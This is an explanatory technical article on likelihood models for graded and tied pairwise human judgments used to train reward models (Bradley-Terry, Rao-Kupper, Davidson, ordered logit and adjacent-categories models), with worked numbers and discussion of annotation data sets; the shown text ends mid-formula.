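# Likelihoods for graded pairwise human judgments in reward modelling

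## What is a graded comparison, and how does a reward model learn from pairs?

A graded comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better and by how much, on an ordered scale that may include a tie. Companies that train chatbots collect many of these judgments from annotators, who read a prompt and two responses, then pick a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better". Developers use the grades to train a reward model, a neural network that gives a response a single numerical score, and the scores guide the training of the chatbot. The usual formula for fitting a reward model goes back to a 1952 model of contests with a winner and a loser, and it has no term for how much better one response is than the other.

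*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a data set from the chip maker NVIDIA, includes a pair of responses to a prompt that asks for a list of four actions that increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 lists tree planting, algae, green spaces and indoor plants under d, e, f and g. Response 2 uses capital letters, and two of its four items are respiration and exercise, which consume oxygen. Response 1 was rated "much better" (Meta calls its top grade "significantly better"). A training loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, and for this pair it should clearly fall as the score of Response 1 rises above that of Response 2. It is less obvious how the loss should treat the word "much". Developers could ignore the word, require a wider gap between the scores, or count the pair several times, and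 each choice assumes something different about how people use the word.

### What the scores are for

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the default design, in which engineers add a small linear layer that turns the network's last internal state into one number, r(x,a), the reward of response a to prompt x. Developers can then sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, or use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot (the "policy") more likely to write high-reward responses. Meta's researchers did both for the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023). During reinforcement learning, they reduced the reward by a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the policy's starting point.

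Picking the best of several responses depends only on the order of the rewards. In reinforcement learning their sizes count too. Write D = r(x,a) − r(x,b) for the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, π₀ for the starting policy, and π for the policy that does best on reward minus penalty. Then

π(a|x) / π(b|x) = [π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)] × exp(D/β).

Doubling D squares the last factor. The grade "much" therefore matters in practice, because a reward model can put every pair in the right order and still do damage, for instance by giving a tidier layout the same weight as a corrected error.

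The general level of the rewards drops out. Add 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt, and neither the order nor the odds change. Comparisons could not reveal the level anyway: Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two judges can give identical preferences although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. On the test set RewardBench, the best model of Wang and colleagues produced rewards from −33.50 to 2.654, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. (Meta did apply an absolute cut-off, 0.15 on a separate safety score, but it had trained the safety model with an auxiliary loss on top of the pairwise one.)

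### From noisy judgments to a probability

Nobody observes D. The classical models start from a judge who perceives the quality of each response with some error, as r(x,a) + e_a and r(x,b) + e_b. The judge prefers a when the first sum is larger, which means when D + e > 0, with e = e_a − e_b. Let F(z) be the probability that e falls below z, and suppose that errors in the two directions are equally likely. Then

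P(a beats b) = P(e > −D) = F(D).

F turns a reward difference into a probability, and statisticians call it the link function. If e follows the logistic distribution, F is s(D) = 1/(1 + exp(−D)), and the result is the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two independent errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, follows this logistic distribution. If e follows the normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model.

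The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves nearly coincide in the middle once the scale of one is stretched by a factor of about 1.7, so the choice between them matters mainly in the tails. At D = 6, the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse response a 0.25% chance of winning, and the matching Thurstone model gives it about 0.02%.

In Cattelan's running example, students in Vienna compared six universities, two at a time, as places for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Cattelan splits the undecided evenly and fits a Thurstone model to all fifteen pairings at once, with Stockholm's score fixed at zero. London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561. Under the normal curve, the difference of 0.421 gives London a 66% chance of being chosen over Paris. This matches London's raw share once the undecided are split, even though the model has only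 five free parameters for fifteen pairings.

### Likelihood and the standard loss

A likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the observed labels, seen as a function of the model's parameters. For any one pair, the probabilities of all possible labels must sum to one, as s(D) and s(−D) do. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. If ten judges compare the same two responses and seven prefer a, the likelihood is s(D)⁷ × (1 − s(D))³, which peaks where s(D) = 0.7, at D = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Win-or-lose labels therefore carry information about the size of D, through the rate at which judges disagree.

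Reward-model data seldom offer ten judges per pair. A developer multiplies the likelihoods of many pairs, takes the logarithm, and flips the sign to get something to minimise. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log s(D),

where D is now the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. Take the oxygen pair, and suppose that a half-trained reward model gives Response 1 a reward of 1.2 and Response 2 a reward of 0.4. Then D = 0.8, s(D) = 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the two rewards swapped, the loss would be 1.17. With a gap of 3 it would be 0.05. The slope of the loss is −(1 − s(D)), here −0.31, so the pressure to widen the gap fades as the model becomes surer of the right answer, but it never reaches zero. For a single pair with a single label, the best D is infinite. Finite rewards come from the network's having to fit thousands of pairs with the same parameters, and from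 stopping early: Wang and colleagues made one pass over their data because further passes led to overfitting.

The calculation did not use the grade, so every number would be the same if the annotator had ticked "slightly better". Some developers have added the grade by hand, subtracting a margin from D, weighting the loss or softening the label.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does without a separate reward model, but the same likelihoods apply to it. Its starting point is the formula for the best policy above. Solving that formula for D gives

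D = β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)].

The right-hand side contains only log-probabilities from the policy and its frozen starting copy, so a developer can substitute it for D in −log s(D) and train the policy directly on the pairs. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of a by 3 and lowered that of b by 2, then D = 0.5. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as explicit in reinforcement learning from human feedback and implicit in DPO. The substitution works for any likelihood that depends on the two responses only through D, including those with extra parameters for ties or grades. Wang and colleagues applied it to the standard loss and to two hand-adjusted ones.

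### The grades that annotators choose from

Scales differ in the number of grades and in whether a judge may call a tie. The table covers the two data sets already mentioned and three other papers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the successor to Llama 2, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger NVIDIA collection, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user.

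| Source | Grades for the preferred response | Tie option | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Llama 2*, training data | significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better/unsure | none | nothing on account of its grade |
| *Llama 2*, human evaluation | much better, better, slightly better | "About the same" | not training data |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better | none | the two weakest grades |
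| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | much better, better, slightly better | none | pairs with a zero average or a wide spread |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | much better, better, slightly better | none | pairs with a zero average or a wide spread |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | much better, slightly better | "about the same" | "slightly better", when testing models |

HelpSteer annotators chose from six grades, running from −3 to +3 without a zero, or rejected both responses as invalid. Researchers often describe the scale as having seven levels, but the seventh, zero, appears only when the researchers average three annotations and round the result. A zero therefore records disagreement between judges rather than three judgments of no difference.

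Wang and colleagues forced annotators to choose between the responses because they wanted to discourage neutral ratings and make annotators look harder for small differences. The guidelines tell annotators who find no difference to prefer the shorter response, so a tie is recorded as the shorter response being "slightly better". Some annotators still wrote in their comments that the two responses were equal.

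The same guidelines tie the grades partly to kinds of fault. "Slightly better" applies only when the responses do not differ in correctness or in following instructions, while "much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. The grades still track how much the responses differ in helpfulness. Annotators had also rated each response's helpfulness separately, and the difference between the two ratings correlates at 0.90 with the grade. This correlation somewhat overstates how well the grades track helpfulness, because the same people gave the ratings just before they compared the responses.

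Published counts per grade are scarce. In HelpSteer2, "slightly better" accounts for 33% of pairs, the two stronger grades together for about 45%, and zero for 22%. Meta only plotted its shares, but they can be partly inferred from its accuracy figures. On the helpfulness test set, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, and on 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% of pairs in the three successively weaker grades. Its overall accuracy of 63.2% is below the unweighted mean of 66.0%, so the test set must be weighted towards the weaker grades.

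Wang and colleagues show that the distribution of grades in HelpSteer3 differs by vendor. Scale AI's annotators labelled the English and coding subsets, where the grades have two peaks, near −2 and +2. A different vendor labelled the multilingual subset, where the grades have a single peak at zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor's training encouraged stronger preferences, but they note that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality. If the training explanation is right, "better" stands for a smaller reward difference in one pool of annotators than in the other.

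### What developers throw away

Although grades take effort to collect, most developers do not model them. Lambert, whose book is current to November 2026, writes that the most common practice is to reduce the grades to chosen and rejected, and that no use of the magnitude has become standard. Language models now also do part of the labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), they worked from nearly the same guideline as the human annotators. The statistical problem is the same whether a person or a model does the judging.

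Many developers also drop the weak grades. For Llama 3, Meta kept only "significantly better" and "better" pairs, both for the reward model and for DPO. The argument is that weak labels are unreliable about which response is better. Meta's 54.7% on the lowest grade of Llama 2 is close to a coin flip. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged 75 pairs a second time. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs they had first graded "much better" and 58.6% of those they had graded "slightly better". I would not rely on that gap, because only 29 pairs were graded "slightly better" and the standard error of the difference is about 11 points.

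 A participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as inconsistent, although such a change is small.

The HelpSteer filters leave only pairs whose retained annotations all favour the same response. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. They then dropped every pair whose average rounded to zero, which reduced the data from 9,125 pairs to 7,118. If three annotations span at most two points but disagree about which response is better, each must be −1 or +1. Their average is then −1/3 or +1/3, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. Suppose three judges compare each pair independently, and each prefers a with probability s(D). The odds that they all choose a rather than all choose b are exp(D) cubed, or exp(3D). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the unanimous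 pairs will therefore estimate the difference as 3D instead of D. For example, a response that wins 60% of single judgments wins 77% of the unanimous pairs.

The stretch is uneven, because some pairs had three annotators and others had five, from whom the researchers kept the three who agreed most. A uniform stretch would do little harm, since a larger β would cancel it. The filters also raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878, but part of that rise follows automatically from removing disagreements.

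The larger problem with discarding near-equal pairs is that their labels can be good evidence that D is close to zero, even when they are almost useless for telling which response is better. A data set of clear wins contains no such evidence. Discarding these pairs also removes more data as chatbots improve. Over Meta's fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" labels rose steeply because annotators were comparing responses from ever stronger models. Keeping the pairs helps little under the Bradley-Terry model, which has only two outcomes, so an "unsure" has to be entered as a win for one side.

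## How can a model give ties a probability of their own?

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) argue in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that annotators need a tie option. Their example comes from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired chatbot responses with human preferences. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The reward difference between the two, averaged over ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, is 0.0027.

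A likelihood that includes ties must divide a total probability of one among three outcomes. Statisticians found two ways to do this, each with one extra parameter. Glenn and David (1960) and Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges miss small differences. Davidson (1970) started from a rule about odds.

### A threshold of perception

*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, reports that researchers at the time often forbade ties in paired comparisons, while others ignored them or divided them equally or at random between the two items. Forbidding ties assumes that a judge can perceive every difference, however small. The thesis replaces this assumption with a threshold t, so that the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −t and t.

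The judge reports a when the perceived difference, D + e, exceeds t, reports b when it falls below −t, and otherwise calls a tie. If the error e follows the logistic distribution, the result is the Rao-Kupper model:

P(a wins) = s(D − t)

P(b wins) = s(−D − t)

P(tie) = 1 − s(D − t) − s(−D − t) = (v² − 1) × s(D − t) × s(−D − t), where v = exp(t).

The last form comes from putting the two win probabilities over a common denominator. When t = 0, v = 1, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. A response whose reward is higher by exactly the threshold t wins outright half the time.

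Glenn and David's model has the same structure but assumes normal errors, so the normal curve replaces s. Cattelan fits it to the Vienna students' choices between universities and estimates t at 0.153. For London against Paris, the fitted probabilities are 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. The students' actual shares were 61%, 30% and 9%.

Robotics researchers were using a tie option in reward learning well before 2024. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a household robot that asks its owner whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Few owners could tell the difference, so the researchers added an "About Equal" answer to the usual choice model, citing three earlier papers that offered one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models this answer with a "minimum perceivable difference" parameter,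 an idea it credits to Krishnan. Setting the parameter to zero gives the standard model. Liu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to model human preference with the Rao-Kupper model. That may be true for chatbots, but reward learning had already used the idea of a perception threshold.

### Luce's choice axiom and the geometric mean

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If "tie" counts as another option, adding it should leave the odds of a over b at exp(D), their value under the Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. At D = 1 and v = 3, its odds of a over b are 4.35 rather than exp(1) = 2.72.

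Luce's axiom fixes the ratio of wins to losses but leaves the share of ties open. Davidson therefore added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(tie) = d × √(P(a wins) × P(b wins)).

The axiom gives P(b wins) = exp(−D) × P(a wins). Substituting this into the tie formula gives P(tie) = d × exp(−D/2) × P(a wins). The three probabilities must sum to one, so

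P(a wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D) + d × exp(−D/2)).

In this model, a win for a, a win for b and a tie have the weights exp(D/2), exp(−D/2) and d, respectively, and the probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. The model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when d = 0.

Papers define the tie parameter differently. Here d is defined as in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019), so equal items tie with probability d/(2 + d). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies its parameter by 2, so its value of 1 corresponds to d = 2. Copying a value from one paper into the other's formula would halve or double the weight of ties.

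### The two models compared

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time. This requires v = 3 in the Rao-Kupper model (a threshold of log 3 ≈ 1.10) and d = 2 in the Davidson model.

| Model | D | a wins | Tie | b wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rao-Kupper, v = 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Rao-Kupper, v = 3 | 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Rao-Kupper, v = 3 | 2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% |
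| Davidson, d = 2 | 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Davidson, d = 2 | 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| Davidson, d = 2 | 2 | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% |

Most of the gap between the models comes from measuring D on different scales. A Davidson difference of 1.5 gives 46%, 44% and 10%, which is close to the Rao-Kupper row for D = 1. The models still differ when one response is far better. Under Rao-Kupper, the ratio of ties to losses for the better response can never exceed v² − 1, which is 8 here. Under Davidson, the ratio is d × exp(D/2), which grows without limit as D increases. If poor responses sometimes tie with excellent ones but almost never beat them, the Davidson model should fit better.

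Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, calls the choice between the models a matter of "intuitive appeal" and reports that they give very similar results in applications. This is fair for rankings and fitted probabilities, but not for the size of D. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives an example of 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 ties. Both models reproduce this record exactly, because each has two free parameters for the one pair, but the Davidson model puts D at 1.39 and the Rao-Kupper model puts it at 0.93. A developer who uses one model throughout can correct for most of this difference by retuning β, but rewards from the two models should not be pooled.

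The rate at which equal responses tie depends on the task, so it seems better to estimate the tie parameter along with the rewards than to fix it in advance by assuming a rate of one half. In *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, people called about 60% of very similar pairs of behaviours indistinguishable, which would mean v = 4 or d = 3. Cattelan's threshold for the Vienna students implies a tie rate of only 12% between equal universities, or roughly v = 1.3 and d = 0.3.

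An estimated tie parameter may still be too simple if it is the same for every pair. In the Vienna data, Milan's score is 0.09 below Barcelona's and 0.08 below St. Gallen's. Yet 67 of 303 students had no preference between Milan and Barcelona, while only 28 had none between Milan and St. Gallen. A model whose tie rate depends only on D cannot produce both numbers. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that a single tie parameter fits votes between chatbots poorly.

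### What a tie label does during training

For a pair with a tie label, the loss is −log P(tie). Its slope with respect to D is

P(a wins) − P(b wins) under Rao-Kupper, and

½ × (P(a wins) − P(b wins)) under Davidson.

Both slopes are zero at D = 0 and otherwise have the same sign as D. Since training moves D against the slope, a tie label pulls D towards zero. If a half-trained reward model puts the two running responses 2 apart and the annotator has called a tie, the slope is 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson. As D grows, the slopes approach 1 and ½. The Rao-Kupper slope is larger because that model gives a tie between very unequal responses a lower probability, which eventually shrinks like exp(−D), while Davidson's shrinks like exp(−D/2).

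If a developer records this tie as a Bradley-Terry win for one response, training raises that response's reward relative to the other's, even though the annotator saw no difference. This either widens the gap between the two rewards or closes it and then opens it in the other direction. Chen and colleagues used both tie likelihoods in DPO and report that tied pairs, which lower performance in ordinary DPO, did not lower it with these likelihoods.

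### Dropping the ties

Bradley cites a 1952 proof by Hemelrijk that the most powerful test of whether two items differ omits ties. He adds that the right treatment of ties depends on the purpose, and that someone estimating a product's market share would need to think about them differently. A reward model has to estimate how large each difference is, so Hemelrijk's result does not settle whether it should omit ties.

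Under the Davidson model, dropping ties leaves D correct. Among the judgments that name a winner, a wins with probability

exp(D/2) / (exp(D/2) + exp(−D/2)) = s(D),

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The cost is precision, and it depends on D. If d is known, keeping the ties gives no extra precision at D = 0. At D = 2 it gives as much as 54% more comparisons would, because a better response that often ties is probably not better by much. These figures assume many judgments of the same or similar pairs. A pair that one annotator judges once and calls a tie simply disappears from the data.

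Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties inflates D. The log-odds among the remaining judgments are

D + log[(1 + v × exp(D)) / (v + exp(D))].

Near D = 0 this is D multiplied by 2v/(v + 1), or 1.5 when v = 3. The worse response wins outright only if the judge's error is large enough to reverse the reward difference and pass the threshold on the other side. Such upsets are rare, so the decisive judgments look more one-sided than the judge's perception is. With v = 3, a true difference of 1 becomes 1.47 and a true difference of 2 becomes 2.80. The excess levels off at log v, here 1.10, so large differences are stretched by a smaller factor than small ones, and a single change to β cannot correct both.

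### Counting a tie as half a win

Chess tournaments award half a point for a draw, and analysts of other comparisons often do the same. Ameli and colleagues describe this practice at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between pairs of chatbots: the analysts added half of the ties to each side's wins. In reward learning, *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) gives each of two equal robot movements a preference of 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model trained on such labels fits

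s(estimated D) = P(a wins) + ½ × P(tie).

Under Rao-Kupper, the right-hand side is the average of s(D − t) and s(D + t), two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. This average rises more gently than s(D), so the estimate of D is too close to zero. When D is near zero, the estimate is about 4v/(1 + v)² times the true value, or 0.75 times when v = 3.

Under Davidson with d = 2, half-win scoring exactly halves every reward difference. Edwards explains this by noting that the probability that a wins simplifies to s(D/2)², as if each judgment consisted of two independent Bradley-Terry contests with a reward difference of D/2. A response wins the judgment if it wins both contests, and the judgment is a tie if each response wins one. Half-win scoring measures the share of contests that a wins, which is s(D/2).

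The slopes of the loss also show that training settles at a smaller D with half-win labels than under Davidson. At D = 2, a half-win label pulls D down with a slope of 0.38, compared with 0.23 for a tie under Davidson. A win pushes D up with a slope of only 0.12, compared with 0.27.

| Treatment of ties | Rao-Kupper, true D = 1 | Rao-Kupper, true D = 2 | Davidson, true D = 1 | Davidson, true D = 2 |
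| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give them their own probability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Drop them | 1.47 | 2.80 | 1 | 2 |
| Count each as half a win | 0.77 | 1.61 | 0.5 | 1 |

These numbers assume that equal responses tie half the time. If they tie with probability p, then for small differences, dropping ties multiplies D by 1 + p under Rao-Kupper, and half-win scoring multiplies it by 1 − p². Under Davidson the factors are 1 and 1 − p. When ties are rare, all four factors are close to 1, so the choice matters little. When Cattelan analysed the Vienna data, London's score was 0.982 with the ties split and 0.998 with a threshold, and no other score changed by more than 0.005. She warns that the results can differ when many judges express no preference.

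Counting a tie as half a win recovers the order of items better than the size of the differences between them. As Firth and colleagues explain, the Davidson model itself uses only each item's wins plus half its ties, and the total number of ties. If every pair of items is compared equally often, the model ranks the items as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie. The Rao-Kupper model does not always give the same ranking.

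Edwards also defends half-win scoring as a way to estimate the size of the difference in strength, drawing on an objection to Davidson's model by the statistician H. A. David. If each tie counts as half a point, a record of 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 ties gives the same score as one of 48 wins, 24 losses and no ties, 48 points to 24. Davidson's model estimates that the first player is four times as strong as the second from the first record, but only twice as strong from the second record. Edwards finds this undesirable, since many draws between two players suggest that they are close in strength.

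His first remedy was a model in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their expected scores. But with three players, this model can rank someone with a lower total score above someone with a higher one. He therefore recommends estimating the strengths from scores that count a tie as half a win, then estimating the tie parameter with those strengths held fixed.

The disagreement is partly about what "strength" means. If D is defined by expected scores, half-win scoring is correct by definition. But the estimate then depends on how readily annotators call ties, which is a problem for a reward model. Suppose that the Davidson model is true and D = 1. Half-win scoring would give an estimate of 1 for annotators who have no tie option and obey Luce's axiom, but 0.5 for annotators who tie on half of all equal pairs, even though both groups compare the same responses. A developer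 who merges the two data sets would train on a mixture of scales.

### When annotators must choose

Many data sets have no tie option at all. Liu and colleagues ask what happens if the Rao-Kupper model describes the annotators, but the form makes them pick a winner. They assume that an annotator who would have called a tie flips a fair coin. On average, each response then receives half of the would-be ties, so the bias is the same as with half-win scoring. They give it as an exact formula:

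estimated D = D + log[(2v + (1 + v²) × exp(−D)) / (1 + v² + 2v × exp(−D))].

This formula comes from writing P(a wins) + ½ × P(tie) and P(b wins) + ½ × P(tie) over their common denominator, dividing the first by the second, and taking the logarithm. The added term always has the opposite sign to D, so the estimate is too close to zero. Its size is at most log[(1 + v²)/(2v)], which is 0.51 at v = 3 and 0.96 at v = 5. These values are large on the scale of real reward models, since the ten reward models' average difference lay between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs.

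The result depends heavily on the assumption that annotators flip a coin when they would otherwise report a tie. An annotator who slightly prefers a, but would report a tie if the form allowed one, may well choose a when the form requires a choice. If all annotators followed their slight preferences in this way, a would win whenever D + e is positive, which happens with probability s(D). The labels would then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the bias would be zero. Real annotators probably fall between flipping a coin and always following a slight preference, since Meta's 54.7% agreement on the weakest Llama 2 grade is a little above what coin flips would give.

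Annotators may also follow a rule, like the HelpSteer2 instruction to prefer the shorter response. Their forced choices would then train the reward model to favour shorter responses, and the formula does not account for that error.

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for data without ties. At each training step, their algorithm takes the reward model's current difference, solves the formula for the true D that would have produced it, and puts that D into the Bradley-Terry loss. As printed, the algorithm seems to correct in the wrong direction. Training makes the solved D match the ordinary Bradley-Terry estimate, which is already too small, and the reward model's own difference is smaller still. With v = 3 and a true difference of 2, ordinary training gives 1.61 and the corrected training gives 1.28.

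Two simple changes would recover the 2. A developer could train the reward model as usual and solve the formula once at the end. Alternatively, the training loss could be

−log(½ × [s(D − t) + s(D + t)]),

where D is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. This is the likelihood of a forced choice under Liu and colleagues' own assumptions. Forced choices alone say little about t, however, so its value would have to come from other data in which annotators could call a tie.

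In Liu and colleagues' experiment with a small language model of 160 million parameters, the printed correction raised test accuracy from 53% to 60% at v = 5. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, and the correction does not change the sign of D, so the gain is not evidence that the size of D is right. For more direct evidence about size, they ran a simulation with known rewards, comparing the full Rao-Kupper likelihood, trained with tie labels, against the Bradley-Terry loss with ties assigned at random. The Rao-Kupper likelihood reduced the average error in D by 0.021 at v = 2 and 0.035 at v = 10. The direction agrees with the theorem, but the reductions are far below the largest biases that the formula allows, which are 0.22 and 1.62 respectively.

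## How do these models extend to several grades of better and worse?

The Rao-Kupper model cuts the scale of perceived difference in two places, and adding more cuts extends it to grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". The Davidson model gives every outcome a weight, so it needs an additional weight for each added grade. Agresti (1992) developed both extensions in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*. His main example is a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on seven grades from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Glenn and David, Rao and Kupper, and Davidson had all illustrated their models with the same experiment, but their models had only three outcomes and could not use the strength of a preference.

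### Cutting up the perceived difference

In the cumulative link model, a judge perceives D + e, as before, and thresholds t_k divide the scale of perceived difference into intervals, one for each grade. The judge reports the grade whose interval contains D + e. With a logistic link, statisticians call the model ordered logit, and its probabilities are

P(perceived difference above t_k) = s(D − t_k)

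P(grade between t_k and t_k+1) = s(D − t_k) − s(D − t_k+1).

The highest grade has no upper threshold, so its second term is 0. The lowest grade has no lower threshold, so its first term is 1. When the probabilities are added, every other term cancels, so the total is 1.

The thresholds also have to be symmetric about zero. "a is slightly better than b" and "b is slightly worse than a" are the same judgment, so its probability should not depend on which response the developer lists first. Swapping the responses turns D into −D and reverses the order of the grades. The probabilities stay the same only if the thresholds come in pairs, t and −t. If the number of grades is even, the number of thresholds is odd, so the middle threshold must be zero.

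HelpSteer annotators use a scale with three grades each way and no tie. If the thresholds are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and D = 1, the six probabilities are as follows.

| Grade | Perceived difference | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a much better | above 2 | s(−1) | 26.9% |
| a better | 1 to 2 | s(0) − s(−1) | 23.1% |
| a slightly better | 0 to 1 | s(1) − s(0) | 23.1% |
| b slightly better | −1 to 0 | s(2) − s(1) | 15.0% |
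| b better | −2 to −1 | s(3) − s(2) | 7.2% |
| b much better | below −2 | 1 − s(3) | 4.7% |

The probabilities of the three grades in favour of a add up to 73.1%, which is s(1), the Bradley-Terry probability. The ordered logit therefore makes the same prediction as Bradley-Terry about which response the judge prefers, and also predicts the grade.

Agresti interprets D in this model through odds. The odds that a judge rates a as better by at least some amount are exp(2D) times the odds that the judge rates b as better by at least that amount. In the example, the odds of "a much better" are 0.37 and the odds of "b much better" are 0.05, a ratio of 7.4, and the ratio is the same for "better or much better".

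The most probable grade in the table is "much better", although D = 1 lies on the border between "slightly better" and "better". This happens because the error's standard deviation of 1.8 is large next to intervals of width 1, and the top interval has no upper end. "Slightly better" is the most probable grade for D from 0 to about 0.84, and "much better" is the most probable above that. "Better" is not the most probable grade at any D. Predicting the grade whose interval contains D therefore sometimes gives a different answer from picking the most probable grade, although Afsharrad and colleagues treat the two procedures as equivalent.

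### Comparing each grade with its neighbour

Agresti's other family, the adjacent-categories model, starts from the odds between neighbouring grades. It gives each grade j a weight w_j and a score v_j:

P(grade j) = w_j × exp(v_j × D) / (sum of w_i × exp(v_i × D) over all grades i).

Dividing the formula for one grade by the formula for the grade below it gives

log[P(grade j+1) / P(grade j)] = log(w_j+1 / w_j) + (v_j+1 − v_j) × D.

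The log-odds between two grades are linear in D, with a slope equal to the difference between their scores. The weights determine how often judges use each grade when the responses are equal. Swapping a and b must again change nothing, so mirrored grades need equal weights and opposite scores.

For six grades, evenly spaced scores are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Each step up the scale multiplies the odds by exp(D). The odds are exp(D) for "a slightly better" against "b slightly better", exp(3D) for "a better" against "b better", and exp(5D) for "a much better" against "b much better".

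The ribbon scale has a "no preference" grade, so Agresti's scores run from −3 to 3. For ribbon 3 against ribbon 4, he estimates that the odds of a preference favouring ribbon 3 are 3.4 if the preference is mild, 11.5 if it is moderate, and 38.9 if it is strong. The odds for moderate and strong preferences are the square and the cube of the odds for a mild one. Agresti finds this model simpler to interpret than the cumulative one because each of its odds refers to a single grade rather than a group of grades.

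### Two and three outcomes

Both families contain the models from the previous section. With two outcomes, both are the Bradley-Terry model. The cumulative model has one threshold, which must be zero, so *a* wins with probability s(D). The adjacent-categories model has equal weights and scores of ½ and −½, which give the same probability.

With three outcomes, the cumulative model has thresholds −t and t and is the Rao-Kupper model. With scores of ½, 0 and −½ and weights of 1, d and 1, the adjacent-categories model gives the Davidson weights exp(D/2), d and exp(−D/2). Agresti spaces his scores one unit apart, so his D is half of Davidson's. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal curve in the cumulative model gives Thurstone's model for two outcomes and Glenn and David's for three.

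### How different are the two families?

Agresti fitted both families to the ribbon data and found no clear difference in fit. His measure of misfit should be near 53 if a model is correct. It was 48.2 for the adjacent-categories model, 49.8 for the ordered logit and 54.8 for the cumulative model with a normal link. With only 300 judgments spread over 70 cells, this test could have missed a moderate flaw in any of the three models.

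The two models estimate D on different scales. Ribbon 3 leads ribbon 4 by 0.61 in the adjacent-categories model and by 1.94 in the ordered logit. Rewards from the two families should therefore not be pooled, for the same reason as with Davidson and Rao-Kupper.

The ribbon thresholds are also far from evenly spaced. In the ordered logit they are ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, so "mild" covers an interval of 0.46 and "moderate" an interval of 1.57. Secretaries who noticed a difference rarely called it mild. Evenly spaced thresholds set by hand would have described these judges poorly.

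The weights in the adjacent-categories model allow for uneven use of the grades, but the model separately assumes that the scores are evenly spaced. When Agresti estimated the scores as well, mild, moderate and strong preferences scored 1.93, 2.32 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The odds in favour of ribbon 3 became 8.1, 12.4 and 25.9 for those three grades. The two extra parameters reduced the misfit only from 48.2 to 45.6, so 300 judgments were too few to determine the spacing.

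The families differ more when one response is far ahead. Under the ordered logit in the running example, at least 1.8% of the judgments that fall short of "a much better" are "b much better", however large D is. In the adjacent-categories model, this share shrinks towards zero as D grows. The ordered logit can therefore accommodate a few extreme reversals, such as those from annotators who click the wrong end of the scale.

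### How a grade moves D during training

Training raises the log-probability of the observed grade, so the slope of that log-probability with respect to D is the push that a label gives to D. In the adjacent-categories model the push is

v_j − (sum of v_i × P(grade i) over all grades i),

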